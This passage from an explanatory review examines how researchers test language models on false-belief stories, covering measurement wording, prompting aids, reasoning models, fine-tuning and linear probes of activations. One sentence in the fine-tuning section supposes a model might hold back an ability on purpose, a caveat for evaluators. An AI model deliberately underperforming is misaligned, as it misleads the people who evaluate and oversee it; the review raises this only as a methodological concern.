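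The researchers called a model "sensitive" if its log-odds were reliably lower when the character had seen the move. This is a weaker standard than being usually right, because a model that leans strongly towards one of the places can meet it and still name the wrong place half the time. In a supplementary test of seven larger models, all seven were sensitive, but one of them, an instruction-tuned version of Mixtral 8x7B, had an accuracy of only 57.8%.

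The researchers also checked whether sentence completion had put the instruction-tuned models at a disadvantage. They gave 21 of these models a question in each model's own chat format. Average accuracy was 62%, compared with 59.4% for completions, but the best models did not improve.

On these items, the models did slightly better when asked a question than when given a sentence to finish, the reverse of what one might expect from Hu and Levy. But the prompt changed little. After the question "Where does David think the wine is?", it began the answer with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two places as before. No model had to write an answer or choose a letter. The experiment shows that asking these models a question doesn't lower their scores much, but it didn't test how much worse they would do in free text.

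### What "thinks" does

The opening of the final sentence mattered far more. When it began "Sean thinks", GPT-3 leaned towards the start place, and when it began "Sean goes to get", it leaned towards the end place, where the book really was. To see how such a lean affects accuracy, suppose that a model has these log-odds (the numbers are invented):

| Final sentence | Sean missed the move | Sean watched the move |
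|---|---|---|
| "Sean goes to get the book from the" | −0.5 (wrong) | −2.0 (right) |
| "Sean thinks the book is in the" | +2.0 (right) | +0.5 (wrong) |

In both rows, the value falls by 1.5 when Sean watches the move, so the model responds to what he knows. Yet it gets only half of the items right, because "thinks" adds 2.5 to both values in the lower row. A researcher who used only "thinks" would report that the model always attributes false beliefs, while one who used only "goes to get" would report that it always names the real location.

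Real models behave somewhat like this. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* tested 17 open models on the 192 passages and found that the word "thinks" raised accuracy on false-belief items and lowered it on true-belief items. The OLMo 2 models show the pattern well. These are their accuracies at the end of the main stage of training, when they were still base models.

| Parameters | Missed the move, "goes to get" | Missed the move, "thinks" | Watched the move, "goes to get" | Watched the move, "thinks" |
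|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

When the prompt used "goes to get", the 7-billion-parameter model almost always named the real location, whatever the character had seen. With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model got 94% of the false-belief items right but only 19% of the true-belief items. The largest model did best with "goes to get", averaging 79% across both kinds of story, compared with 67% for "thinks".

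The verb probably has this effect because people who say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" usually don't know whether Bo went, or know that he didn't. A speaker who knew that Bo had gone would say "Alex knows". A model trained on such sentences may learn to treat "thinks" as a hint that the belief is false.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* re-examined the human answers and found that people, like the models, chose the start place more often after "thinks". This effect in people was close to the middle of the range for the models. The effect of what the character had seen was larger in people than in any of the 41 models. The lean towards false beliefs after "thinks" is therefore not evidence that models read more mechanically than people. The main difference is that the facts of the story outweigh this lean more strongly in people.

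This may also explain why GPT-3.5 did worse on Ullman's altered stories when the sentence contained "believes" or "thinks". The wrong answer was the false belief from the original stories, and these verbs would make that answer more likely whatever else the model understood.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* reports some evidence that the verb itself is responsible, from a steering experiment, in which researchers add a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. They used an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters and computed the average difference between its activations for the two wordings, which they called a "think" vector. For each story, they built the vector from the other 11. When the sentence said "goes to get", adding the vector raised accuracy on false-belief items and lowered it on true-belief items, much as "thinks" does. Subtracting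 the vector raised accuracy on true-belief items with "thinks". But adding it to false-belief items that already had "thinks" lowered accuracy, which did not fit the pattern. The researchers suggest that adding the vector on top of the word was disruptive.

Further training changed the pattern without removing it. Instruction tuning improved scores on false-belief items that said "goes to get", which narrowed the difference between the wordings. Models with extra training in reasoning did worse than base models on those items, and their true-belief scores also fell. But the log-odds measure, which suits base models, uses the probability of the next word and so gives reasoning models no chance to write out their reasoning first. The measure may itself be a task demand for them.

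### How the answers develop during training

A model that works out Sean's belief from the story's events should learn to follow those events first. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested this by giving the 192 passages to OLMo 2 and Pythia models at many points during training.

Models scored above chance on the belief items only when they were large and had been trained on a great deal of text. The Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed at chance even with 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model did no better after 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, towards the end of the main training stage. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* reports that the 7-billion-parameter model passed 80% on a grammar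 test within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the belief items.

Late in the training of the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy suddenly rose on false-belief items with "goes to get" and fell on true-belief items with "thinks". A general shift towards answering with the starting location would produce both changes, so the rise alone is poor evidence that the model had become better at working out beliefs.

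Rivière and colleagues also asked the 13-billion-parameter model about the facts of each story: where the object started, where it ended up, and who moved it. Its accuracy on these questions generally rose earlier than its accuracy on beliefs, and ended higher. One would expect this order if the model used the facts to work out the belief.

Two other results fit less well. The model could not reliably say who had put the object in its starting place, and it tended to name the character who later moved it. But the test asks about the belief of the character who put it there, and in the false-belief stories he holds that belief because he put the object there and missed the move. If the model cannot tell who put it there, it is unclear how it could have derived his belief from the story.

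The other result concerns the character who moves the object. In the story about David's wine, this is Marta, who carries it from the garage to the fridge and so always knows where it is. When the final sentence began "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model still gave the garage the higher probability. It favoured the garage more strongly when David had missed the move, even though the sentence was about Marta. The model seems to detect that somebody in the story is mistaken without firmly linking the mistake to that person. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, GPT-4 had similar trouble with questions about the person who moved the object.

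These findings come from one model and one type of story, but they make it harder to treat a good false-belief score as a sign of competence, even when the measure places few demands on the model.

### Can a researcher always find a flattering measure?

It is reasonable to worry that a researcher who wants a model to succeed could blame every wrong answer on the format and keep changing the format until the model gets it right. In the figures above, the 13-billion OLMo 2 model is right 94% of the time in one column, 19% in another, and 64% on average across all four. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* reports about 74% for the base model of that size on the same 192 passages. The ten-point difference from the 64% average may come from a slightly later stage of training or from how each team computed word probabilities.

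Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose a model has no grasp of belief, and a researcher tries ten measures, each with a 5% risk of a false positive. If the measures were independent, the risk of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Measures taken from the same stories are not independent, so the real risk is usually lower, but still well above 5%.

One safeguard is to choose the measure in advance. Trott and colleagues publicly registered their main analyses beforehand, including the rules for leaving out human participants. The rules excluded 513 of 1,156 participants for getting at least one of two simple questions about the story wrong. If Trott and colleagues had kept these participants and dropped only the answers that named neither place, human accuracy would have been 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. With no exclusions, it would have been 55.8%. A team that chose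 its rules after seeing the data could have announced that GPT-3 beats people. Registration doesn't make a measure good, though, because a researcher can commit in advance to false-belief items that all use the word "thinks".

Reporting every measure helps show how much the result depends on the question. The table of OLMo 2 scores has four columns, so anyone who sees the 94% also sees the 19%. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* also uses a strict score, which counts an item as right only if the model gives the right place with both wordings. Hu and Frank add that the best measure depends on the aim, since looking for hidden knowledge requires a different test from trying to break the system. A failure on the harder test is still a fact about the model, and it matters to anyone who will use the model in that format.

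A question format that favors the model cannot by itself produce good scores on both false-belief stories and true-belief controls. To do well on both, the model has to respond to something that differs between them, which might be what Sean saw or only a phrase such as "while he is away".

Researchers can also test people in the same format. Trott and colleagues had each participant read one passage and finish one sentence, so participants, like GPT-3, could not learn from earlier items. Without the human answers to the 192 passages, the effect of "thinks" would have looked like a defect found only in language models. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, collected human answers for each of six kinds of theory-of-mind test.

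The comparison between models and people is never exact, because nobody can read off the probability that one person gives to "box". *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* used the share of participants who chose each place to compare people with models item by item. The best model's log-odds accounted for 26% of the variation between items in the human answers, so a model with a human-like average may still get different stories wrong than people do.

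The log-odds measure also needs access to a model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of any word they chose in one of its GPT-3.5 models. The large tests of the 192 passages used only open models with at most 72 billion parameters. For the strongest closed models, researchers mostly have to rely on what the model writes.

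## Do hints and written reasoning reveal an ability or supply it?

A model that answers wrongly about Noor's milk may answer correctly after a hint. The hint may have removed an obstacle, such as an unclear question, or supplied part of the reasoning that the test was meant to measure. Researchers have tried aids ranging from the phrase "let's think step by step" to a program that works out what each character believes and leaves the model almost nothing to do.

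### Worked examples and "think step by step"

In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, Moghaddam and Honey (2023) gave four OpenAI models 16 short stories about people's beliefs and ran each story 20 times. They compared a plain question with three aids: an instruction to think step by step, two solved stories with the reasoning written out (a chain of thought), and both together. In one of the solved stories, Anne makes lasagne in a blue dish and leaves, and Ian replaces it with spaghetti. The written solution is that Anne does not know about the spaghetti because she was not there. A model given this example before Noor's story still has to work out what Noor saw and believes, but its prompt already contains an argument that fits her case.

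With both aids, GPT-4 rose from 79% to 100%, GPT-3.5-turbo from 50% to 91%, and davinci-003 from 63% to 83%. People scored 87%. The older davinci-002 did not improve.

Some of the gain had little to do with beliefs. Without help, GPT-3.5-turbo often replied that the story did not contain enough information, which counted as wrong. The solved stories showed that a definite answer was expected. Written reasoning did not always lead to a right answer. In one response, the model wrote that Sarah did not know her shoes were under her bed, then wrongly concluded that she did not expect them where she had left them.

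The study also had no matched true-belief controls. Its control stories were about things like photocopies and maps, and both solved stories end with somebody unaware of a change. A stronger tendency to attribute false beliefs to characters could therefore explain part of the improvement, although in some of the test stories the character can see the result of the change on arriving. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), worked examples generally help on theory-of-mind tests, but telling a model to think step by step without examples has mixed effects.

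### Asking first what the character knows

In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) split the task into two requests, a method they call SimToM. For Noor's story, the first request tells the model to return the whole story if Noor notices the swap, and otherwise only the part before it. The second request gives the model that version and asks what Noor believes. If she missed the swap, that version mentions only oat milk.

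The model still has to recognise whether Noor noticed the swap. Once it has removed the swap from the text, the real contents of the pitcher no longer appear there, so it doesn't have to distinguish her belief from reality. It can answer by copying the only milk still mentioned.

Wilf and colleagues tested the method on BigToM, the source of the Noor story, and on ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories in which characters enter and leave rooms and move objects. The table gives the ToMi results.

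| Method | GPT-3.5, false belief | GPT-3.5, true belief | GPT-4, false belief | GPT-4, true belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 67.3% | 54.3% | 25.5% | 90.8% |
| "Think step by step" | 34.0% | 77.5% | 74.3% | 61.8% |
| SimToM | 81.0% | 51.0% | 87.8% | 81.8% |

Thinking step by step made GPT-3.5 better on true beliefs and worse on false ones, and had the opposite effect on GPT-4. Averaged over both kinds of question, GPT-3.5 fell from 61% to 56% and GPT-4 rose from 58% to 68%, so a good part of the change was a shift in which answer each model tended to give. SimToM raised GPT-4's average to 85%, a real improvement, but GPT-3.5's only to 66%. On BigToM, it raised the score of Llama 2 7B, a small model, from 47.5% to 70.5% on false beliefs but lowered it from 59.8% to 44% on true ones.

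The ToMi version of SimToM also gives the model the rules of the stories, such as that a character in a room knows about everything that happens there. When Wilf and colleagues added these rules to the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5's false-belief score rose from 34% to 78.8%, close to SimToM's 81%. On these stories, the rules may therefore have helped GPT-3.5 more than the separate requests did. But a single prompt with the rules and both steps reached only 58.8%, so how the steps are combined also matters.

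In a further test, people did the editing, and GPT-3.5 answered from the edited text. It got 96% of the false-belief questions right on both test sets. Wilf and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is taking the character's perspective. That seems right, but it also means that people had already done the difficult part for the model.

### Separate scores for perception and belief

In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured two steps of the inference separately. To test perception, they had a model list who perceived the event in each sentence. For Noor's story, it should list Noor for the sentence where she fills the pitcher, but only the coworker for the swap. To test the step from perception to belief, they gave the model the correct list and asked the usual question about the character's belief.

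In the next aid, called PercepToM, the model makes its own list, and a simple program deletes every sentence without the character's name beside it. The model then answers from the remaining sentences. These are the results for the false-belief stories in ToMi.

| Model | Who perceived what | Belief, from the plain story | Belief, given the correct list | Belief, after filtering by the model's own list |
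|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95.0% | 78.0% | 72.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 90.4% | 86.3% | 91.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88.6% | 27.7% | 38.4% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.8% | 80.3% | 32.0% | 74.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.7% | 59.7% | 60.7% | 96.4% |

Claude 3 Sonnet is the clearest example of the pattern. It could usually identify who had seen what, but it got most of the belief questions wrong even when given the correct list. After the program deleted what the character had missed, the model got nearly all of them right.

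The perception score is an average over sentences, so it could hide a serious weakness. In a 12-sentence story, a model that errs only on the sentence where the object moves still scores 92%. The filtering results make this error unlikely for most of the models, because a model that wrongly listed the character as a witness to the move would have kept that sentence in the filtered story.

Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral therefore fail at a step after perception. Jung and colleagues attribute this to weak inhibitory control, the ability to suppress irrelevant information, which psychologists also link to theory of mind in children. The filter cannot confirm this explanation. Deleting the swap removes the distracting fact, but it also means the model no longer has to infer that Noor still believes what she last saw. A model that cannot make that inference would benefit just as much.

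Llama 3 does not fit the pattern. The correct list lowered its score on false beliefs from 80.3% to 32% and raised its score on true beliefs from 45.4% to 81%. Accurate information should not make the false-belief questions harder, so the list, which was in a computer data format, probably changed how the model read the task.

Jung and colleagues also used FANToM, a collection of conversations that people leave and rejoin. A model passes a question set only if it correctly answers five types of question about the same piece of information. GPT-4o identified the listeners with about 98% accuracy in the false-belief conversations, but passed only 1.7% of the sets when given the unfiltered text. Filtering out what a character missed raised this to 56.6%. Llama 3 reached only 14.7% with filtering, so filtering does not always make the questions easy.

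### A program that keeps track of beliefs

SymbolicToM, which Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, does most of the remaining belief tracking for the language model. The program reads the story one sentence at a time and keeps a graph of the true situation, with people, objects and places as points and their relations as lines. It also keeps a separate graph of each character's beliefs, and further graphs of what each character thinks the others believe.

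Suppose Noor fills the pitcher with oat milk and then goes to the storeroom. When the coworker swaps the milk, the program updates the true graph and the coworker's graph, because only the coworker was there. Noor's graph still has oat milk in the pitcher. To answer "What does Noor believe is in the pitcher?", the program finds her graph, retrieves the sentences it came from and gives them to a language model with the question "What is in the pitcher?", which no longer mentions belief.

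On first-order false-belief questions in ToMi, SymbolicToM raised GPT-3's score from 25% to 96% and GPT-4's from 73% to 94%. Macaw, which has only 3 billion parameters, rose from 33% to 79%. When Jung and colleagues ran SymbolicToM with the five models in the table above, all five scored 97.7% on false beliefs and at least 99.7% on true ones. These models differ widely without help, so their identical false-belief scores probably mean that the program is supplying the ability.

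The change of question may matter too. Given only the sentences that the character had correctly perceived, GPT-4o got just 66% of the true-belief questions right, compared with 100% when using SymbolicToM. Jung and colleagues suspect that SymbolicToM's simpler question made the difference. If so, asking where somebody will look was enough to make GPT-4o answer as if that person were mistaken, even when the text it was given contained nothing that the character had missed.

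Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, ran a belief-tracking program with no language model at all. It scored 100% on ToMi and 86.4% on Hi-ToM, a set with up to four layers of belief. It scored only 6.75% on BigToM, because those stories are in ordinary prose that fixed rules cannot easily parse. The researchers had refined the rules on the test stories, though without looking at the answers. When Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B interpreted the text for the program, the BigToM score rose to 95.4%, but the Hi-ToM score rose by less than one point. High scores on ToMi and Hi-ToM with such a program are therefore no evidence that the language model can track beliefs.

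Noor's original story shows why the rules do not transfer. She stays in the café but is busy with something else. SymbolicToM treats everyone in the same place as a witness, so it would probably conclude that she knows about the almond milk.

### What written reasoning adds

A model that must answer immediately runs the story through its layers once before it chooses "oat" or "almond". With 40 layers, its answer can depend on at most 40 layer computations in sequence. If it first writes 50 tokens of reasoning, it runs through its layers again for each token, and each run can use what the earlier ones produced. Once the model has written "Noor did not see the swap", it can start from that result instead of having to derive and use it in one pass.

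This makes it hard to tell whether written reasoning reveals an ability or supplies it. Suppose a model answers "almond" at once but "oat" after writing three sentences of reasoning. It may have worked out Noor's belief while reading the story but failed to use it in the quick answer, or it may have had no record of her belief until it wrote one. The right answer shows only that the model can do the task when it writes out its reasoning.

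Success with a scratchpad is enough for many purposes, because a chatbot can usually write before it answers. But it is weak evidence that the model already tracks Noor's belief as it reads.

Extra text does not help by itself. When Wilf and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write out its reasoning in one response and give its answer in the next, it got only 31.8% of ToMi's false-belief questions right, less than half its score without help. The written steps have to be useful, and producing them is part of the model's contribution unless the prompt has already spelled them out.

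### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models write such steps without prompting, so they might do better on belief questions. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared nine models on Hi-ToM, ToMBench, and ToMATO, a set of questions about conversations between role-playing models. Each cell of the table gives the ordinary model's score first, then the reasoning model's. The two Qwen3 comparisons use the same weights with reasoning switched off and on.

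| Models | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7%, 74.7% | 82.2%, 81.7% | 79.7%, 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, off and on | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, off and on | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |

Reasoning raised scores on ToMBench, lowered them slightly or moderately on ToMATO, and had mixed effects on Hi-ToM. More reasoning could also lower scores, as on Hi-ToM, where o3 scored 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at the highest.

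Gong and colleagues describe this as a collapse of slow thinking, and point out that most of DeepSeek-R1's errors on Hi-ToM came in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. But some of these responses may have been cut off before they reached an answer. At roughly four characters per token, they would be 2,000 to 2,500 tokens long, and the researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever a model's settings allowed it. When they stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, which fits either explanation.

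DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B also did much better on Hi-ToM when Gong and colleagues removed the answer options. Gong and colleagues conclude from the models' written reasoning that the models had been matching options to the story instead of deducing the answer. But the models could evidently work out more answers than they got right with the options, so here the options were a task demand.

Based on their own tests and earlier results, de Haan and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning makes models more robust on belief tasks but does not give them new ways to reason. On this view, the training mostly brings out what the base model could already do, which would explain why reasoning models cope better with changes in wording. But on the questions with four layers of belief, Qwen3-32B also missed many with reasoning that the same weights got right without it. It answered 58 correctly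 in both modes, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without it.

### When does further training teach the ability?

Further training changes the model itself, so it is even harder to tell whether the training revealed an ability or supplied it. A few examples contain little information, so a model that improves greatly after seeing two probably had most of the ability already. Thousands of examples can teach it a new skill, or a rule that works only for stories like those in the examples. A model might also hold back an ability on purpose, and a little training could then restore its score without teaching it anything.

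Sclar and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-3 model, Curie, on 6,000 ToMi examples. Its first-order false-belief score rose from 35% to 99%, and its average over all question types reached 98.5%. They then tested it on new story types built from the same kinds of sentences.

| Story type | Curie before training | Curie after training |
|---|---|---|
| Two false-belief episodes in a row | 37% | 51% |
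| Three characters who move or watch the object | 39% | 68% |
| Several moves among four containers | 57% | 32% |

Training made the model worse on the last type. The trained model also lost about 40 points on false-belief questions when the researchers reworded the sentences of ordinary ToMi stories. On questions with three layers of belief, which the training had not included, a model that always named the original container would have scored 75%, because that was the right answer to six of the eight questions about each story. The trained model scored 76% on these questions, up from 28% before training.

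Held-out story types like these are a good check because a rule that fits only the training stories should fail on them. Another check is to use examples unrelated to beliefs. Moghaddam and Honey placed worked examples about photographs or physical events before the stories that GPT-4 and davinci-003 had failed without help, and accuracy still rose. Such examples cannot have taught the models how seeing leads to believing, so they probably prompted an existing ability to reason in steps. However, the test used only four stories for GPT-4 and six for davinci-003, so the evidence is thin.

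Researchers can also give the same aid, including steering, to a system that lacks the ability. If its score rises as much as a stronger model's, the aid is probably supplying the answer. SymbolicToM brought models of very different strength to the same score, so it probably supplies the answer. There is less sign of this with "Think step by step", since Llama 2 7B scored 28.3% on ToMi's false-belief questions without the prompt and 24% with it.

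Testing an aid on a model that lacks the ability has two weaknesses. The model may fail to benefit only because it cannot follow the instructions, which could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the aid does not supply the ability. Researchers also need to know beforehand that the model lacks the ability, and a low score on a belief test cannot establish that. A program with no language model, like the one Qian and colleagues built, avoids the second problem, but it can test only aids that work without a model.

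## Can a character's belief be read from a model's activations?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. For example, a probe could use the activations produced as the model reads Noor's story to predict whether she believes the pitcher contains oat milk. Unlike hints and further training, a probe doesn't change what the model reads or what it has learned. The model also doesn't have to answer anything, so an awkward question or a strict answer format can't affect the result.

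### How a linear probe works

To probe for Noor's belief, a researcher goes through five steps.

1. Take the story and add a statement at the end, either "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" or "The milk pitcher contains almond milk".
2. Let the model read the text and save its activations at the last token, when it has read both the story and the statement. The saved vector can come from a single attention head or from the residual stream after a layer.
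3. Label the statement twice, as true or false for Noor and as true or false in reality.
4. Train one probe to predict the first label from the saved vectors, and another to predict the second.
5. Test both probes on stories that were not used in training.

Each story comes in two versions and each version goes with two statements, which gives four combinations.

| Story | Statement | For Noor | In reality |
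|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | True | True |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | False | False |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | False | True |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | True | False |

The probe multiplies each number in the activation vector x by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. A function σ then turns the sum into a probability that the statement is true:

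p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Statisticians call this logistic regression. If the sum for one text is 1.1, for example, p is 0.75. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the average penalty over N labelled texts as small as possible:

penalty = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

Here y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. When p is 0.75, the penalty for that text is 0.29 if the statement is true and 1.39 if it is false. The language model itself stays the same throughout.

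If the four combinations are equally common, a probe that uses only reality predicts Noor's belief correctly 50% of the time, because it is right when she saw the swap and wrong when she missed it. A probe that uses only whether she saw the swap also gets 50%. Even if the vector held both facts as separate numbers, no weighted sum of the two could get more than three of the four combinations right (75%). To do better, the probe needs activations in which the model has already combined the two facts.

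### The experiment on Mistral

Later work on belief probes builds on an experiment by Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024). They used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, and BigToM stories like Noor's. They trained separate probes for each of the 32 attention heads in each of the model's 32 layers. They used different stories for the probes than for testing the model's answers.

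Probes could read the true state of affairs from many attention heads in all but the first layers. Probes for the character's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but their accuracy exceeded 80% on a group of heads in the middle layers. Luck probably raised this figure somewhat, since it describes the best of about a thousand heads. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with 100 random splits of the data, the best head averaged 78.3%.

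| What the probe predicts | Layer of the best head | Accuracy | On true-belief stories | On false-belief stories | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 14 | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 50% |
| The character's belief | 10 | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% | 50% |
| Both together, as one of four combinations | 12 | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% | 25% |

The ten best heads for the character's belief were all in layer 10, and all had accuracy reliably above 75%. The margin is small, and the 100 splits reuse the same stories, so new stories might give a less clear result. Still, the best head did about equally well on both kinds of story, whereas a probe that got only three of the four rows right would be perfect on one kind and at chance on the other.

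The high accuracy for reality is less surprising. In an experiment Keller and Eisenmann describe, a classifier used activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to predict with 94% accuracy whether simple statements were true. If a model's activations reflect whether a statement fits what the model learned in training, they may well also reflect whether one fits the story it was just given.

The wording of the statements may also bias the test towards reality rather than Noor's belief. "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" doesn't mention Noor, and nothing in the text prompts the model to consider her point of view. The test would underestimate a model that works out a character's belief only when a question calls for it.

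Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, and on other kinds of items. On ToMi, where the added line was an action such as looking for a belt in the bathtub, most of DeepSeek's heads encoded what was actually true in the story, and a few in the middle layers encoded the character's belief. In Mistral, the heads that gave accurate probes on one set of stories tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.86. This correlation makes it less likely that the probes relied on a quirk of BigToM's wording.

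The researchers also traced which words in a story most affected the activations that the probes relied on. These words described what the character wanted and first did, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character noticed it. A reader needs most of these facts to work out the character's belief, but BigToM stories contain little else.

Accuracy generally rose when a small neural network replaced the linear probe. Some attention heads therefore seem to carry information about beliefs in a form that a weighted sum can't fully recover.

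### Why the answers were worse

Zhu and colleagues also gave Mistral the usual questions with two options. It answered 95% of the true-belief questions correctly, but only 33% of the false-belief questions, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. On the false-belief questions, it usually answered as if the character knew what had really happened.

Yet on false-belief stories, the probe for the best head classified 76.2% of the statements correctly. If the model had not inferred what Noor believes, its activations should not separate statements that match her belief from statements that don't, unless the probe relied on something correlated with her belief. The contrast therefore suggests that the model often had the information but did not use it in its answer.

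But the two scores come from different tasks. The probe classifies one statement at a time, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each question also has two options, but guessing would answer both versions of a story correctly only 25% of the time, and any answer in the wrong format counts as a failure. Mistral answered both versions correctly for 31% of the stories, not far above chance.

The gap is also smaller when true-belief stories are included. Averaged over both kinds of story, the model's answers were 64% correct, compared with 78% for the probe. Mistral tended to answer according to what was actually true in the story, which helped it on the true-belief questions and hurt it on the false-belief ones. The probe was trained on labelled examples of both kinds, so its training didn't encourage this bias. The model was given no examples, so some of its disadvantage may come from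 not having been shown what the test required.

In some of its wrong answers, Mistral stated the right belief. In one story, a cat crushes Juan's tomatoes without his noticing. Mistral chose the letter of the option saying Juan believes the tomatoes are crushed, but then wrote that he believes they are ripe and perfect. It made the same kind of mistake in stories about a projector and a fishing spot. The scoring counted all three answers as wrong, although the right belief can be read from their text without a probe.

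### Larger models and further training

Zhu and colleagues tested only two models, both instruction-tuned and of about the same size. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024; final version 2025) extended the experiment to 12 models. They tested six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and six of Meta's Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion. Four of the 12 were instruction-tuned. The researchers again used BigToM, but took the activations from the residual stream, with one probe for each layer.

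Reality was easy to read in every model. Even the smallest Pythia model reached 95% accuracy, and the larger ones approached 100% within the first layers. The character's belief became readable later, in the intermediate layers, and accuracy depended much more on the model. It was about 80% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and about 60% for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this difference to Llama-2's larger training set, about 2 trillion tokens compared with Pythia's 300 billion.

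In the first layers, the probes for the character's belief scored below chance. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the probes learned accidental features of the training texts. They trained each probe for up to 1,000 rounds, but probes on early layers often overfitted within ten. When they stopped training earlier on one model, the scores rose to chance. They found the same problem when they repeated the experiment on Mistral, where Zhu and colleagues had replaced all scores below 50% with 50%.

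Accidental features should normally give scores near 50%. The scores may have fallen below that because one version of a story was in the training set and another was in the test set. A probe that had learned to call the oat milk statement false, from the version in which Noor sees the swap, would then get it wrong in the version in which she misses the swap. If so, memorising would lower the scores, so it could not explain the good results in the middle layers.

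Accuracy in reading the character's belief rose with model size and with instruction tuning. Tuning raised it by up to 29% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and up to 26% for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, but hardly at all for the largest Llama-2. Accuracy was higher for the tuned 7-billion Llama-2 than for the untuned 13-billion version, and about the same for the tuned Pythia as for the untuned 12-billion one.

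The 26% gain for Pythia is probably relative rather than in percentage points. If the tuned model reached about 60%, as the 12-billion-parameter model did, a 26-point gain would mean the untuned model scored 34%, far below chance. A relative gain of 26% would mean it scored about 48%, which is more plausible.

Bortoletto and colleagues also fitted curves to the rise in accuracy with model size. The fit is very close for Llama-2, but each Llama-2 curve is fitted to only three models, and a curve with two adjustable numbers will often pass close to three points. The general trend is therefore more convincing than its exact shape. It is hard to check whether the trend continues in today's strongest models, because a probe needs activations that companies seldom share.

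The researchers scored the models' answers by the probability of each option, so the models did not have to write anything. The untuned 13-billion Llama-2 still got only 44% of the false-belief questions and 52% of the true-belief questions right, although the best probe of its activations reached about 80%. The gap between probe and answers therefore doesn't depend on the model writing out its answers.

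The 7-billion-parameter model scored exactly 44% on both kinds of question, and answered both versions correctly for 44% of the stories. It got the same three scores on questions about actions and on questions about the belief behind an action. These identical scores look more like the result of a fixed preference for one option than of judgements about the stories.

The untuned 70-billion-parameter model answered 87% of the false-belief questions and 90% of the true-belief questions correctly, so there is much less room for it to know more than its answers show.

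### Shuffled labels and fewer numbers

Larger models have longer activation vectors, which gives a probe more weights to adjust. In the largest Llama-2, the vector after each layer has 8,192 numbers. With so many weights, a probe may fit the training labels by chance, so a high score could reflect the size of the vector more than what the model represents. Bortoletto and colleagues used two controls for this.

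In the first, a control task, they shuffled the labels at random, so that "true" and "false" no longer had anything to do with the stories. The probes then stayed at chance. Real labels gave clearly higher scores than shuffled ones for Llama-2, but Pythia's scores with real labels were generally too low to show much of a difference.

This control can't show whether a probe trained on the real labels uses the character's belief or another feature that correlates with it. No classifier can predict randomly shuffled labels for new texts, however many weights it has, so it should score at chance whether or not the real labels reflect beliefs. The control would reveal an error such as the same text appearing with its label in both the training and test sets.

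The second control reduced the number of weights in the probes. Bortoletto and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. They described each vector by its position along only the first 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 of these directions and trained the probes on those numbers. The probes generally kept most of their accuracy with far fewer numbers than the full vector contains. With shuffled labels, the probes again performed at chance when they used 100 or 1,000 directions.

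The second control is more informative. A probe with 100 numbers has much less room to fit chance patterns than one with 8,192, so the larger models' good scores don't seem to come just from their longer vectors. The result also suggests that the information about beliefs lies in a fairly small part of the activations that varies a lot.

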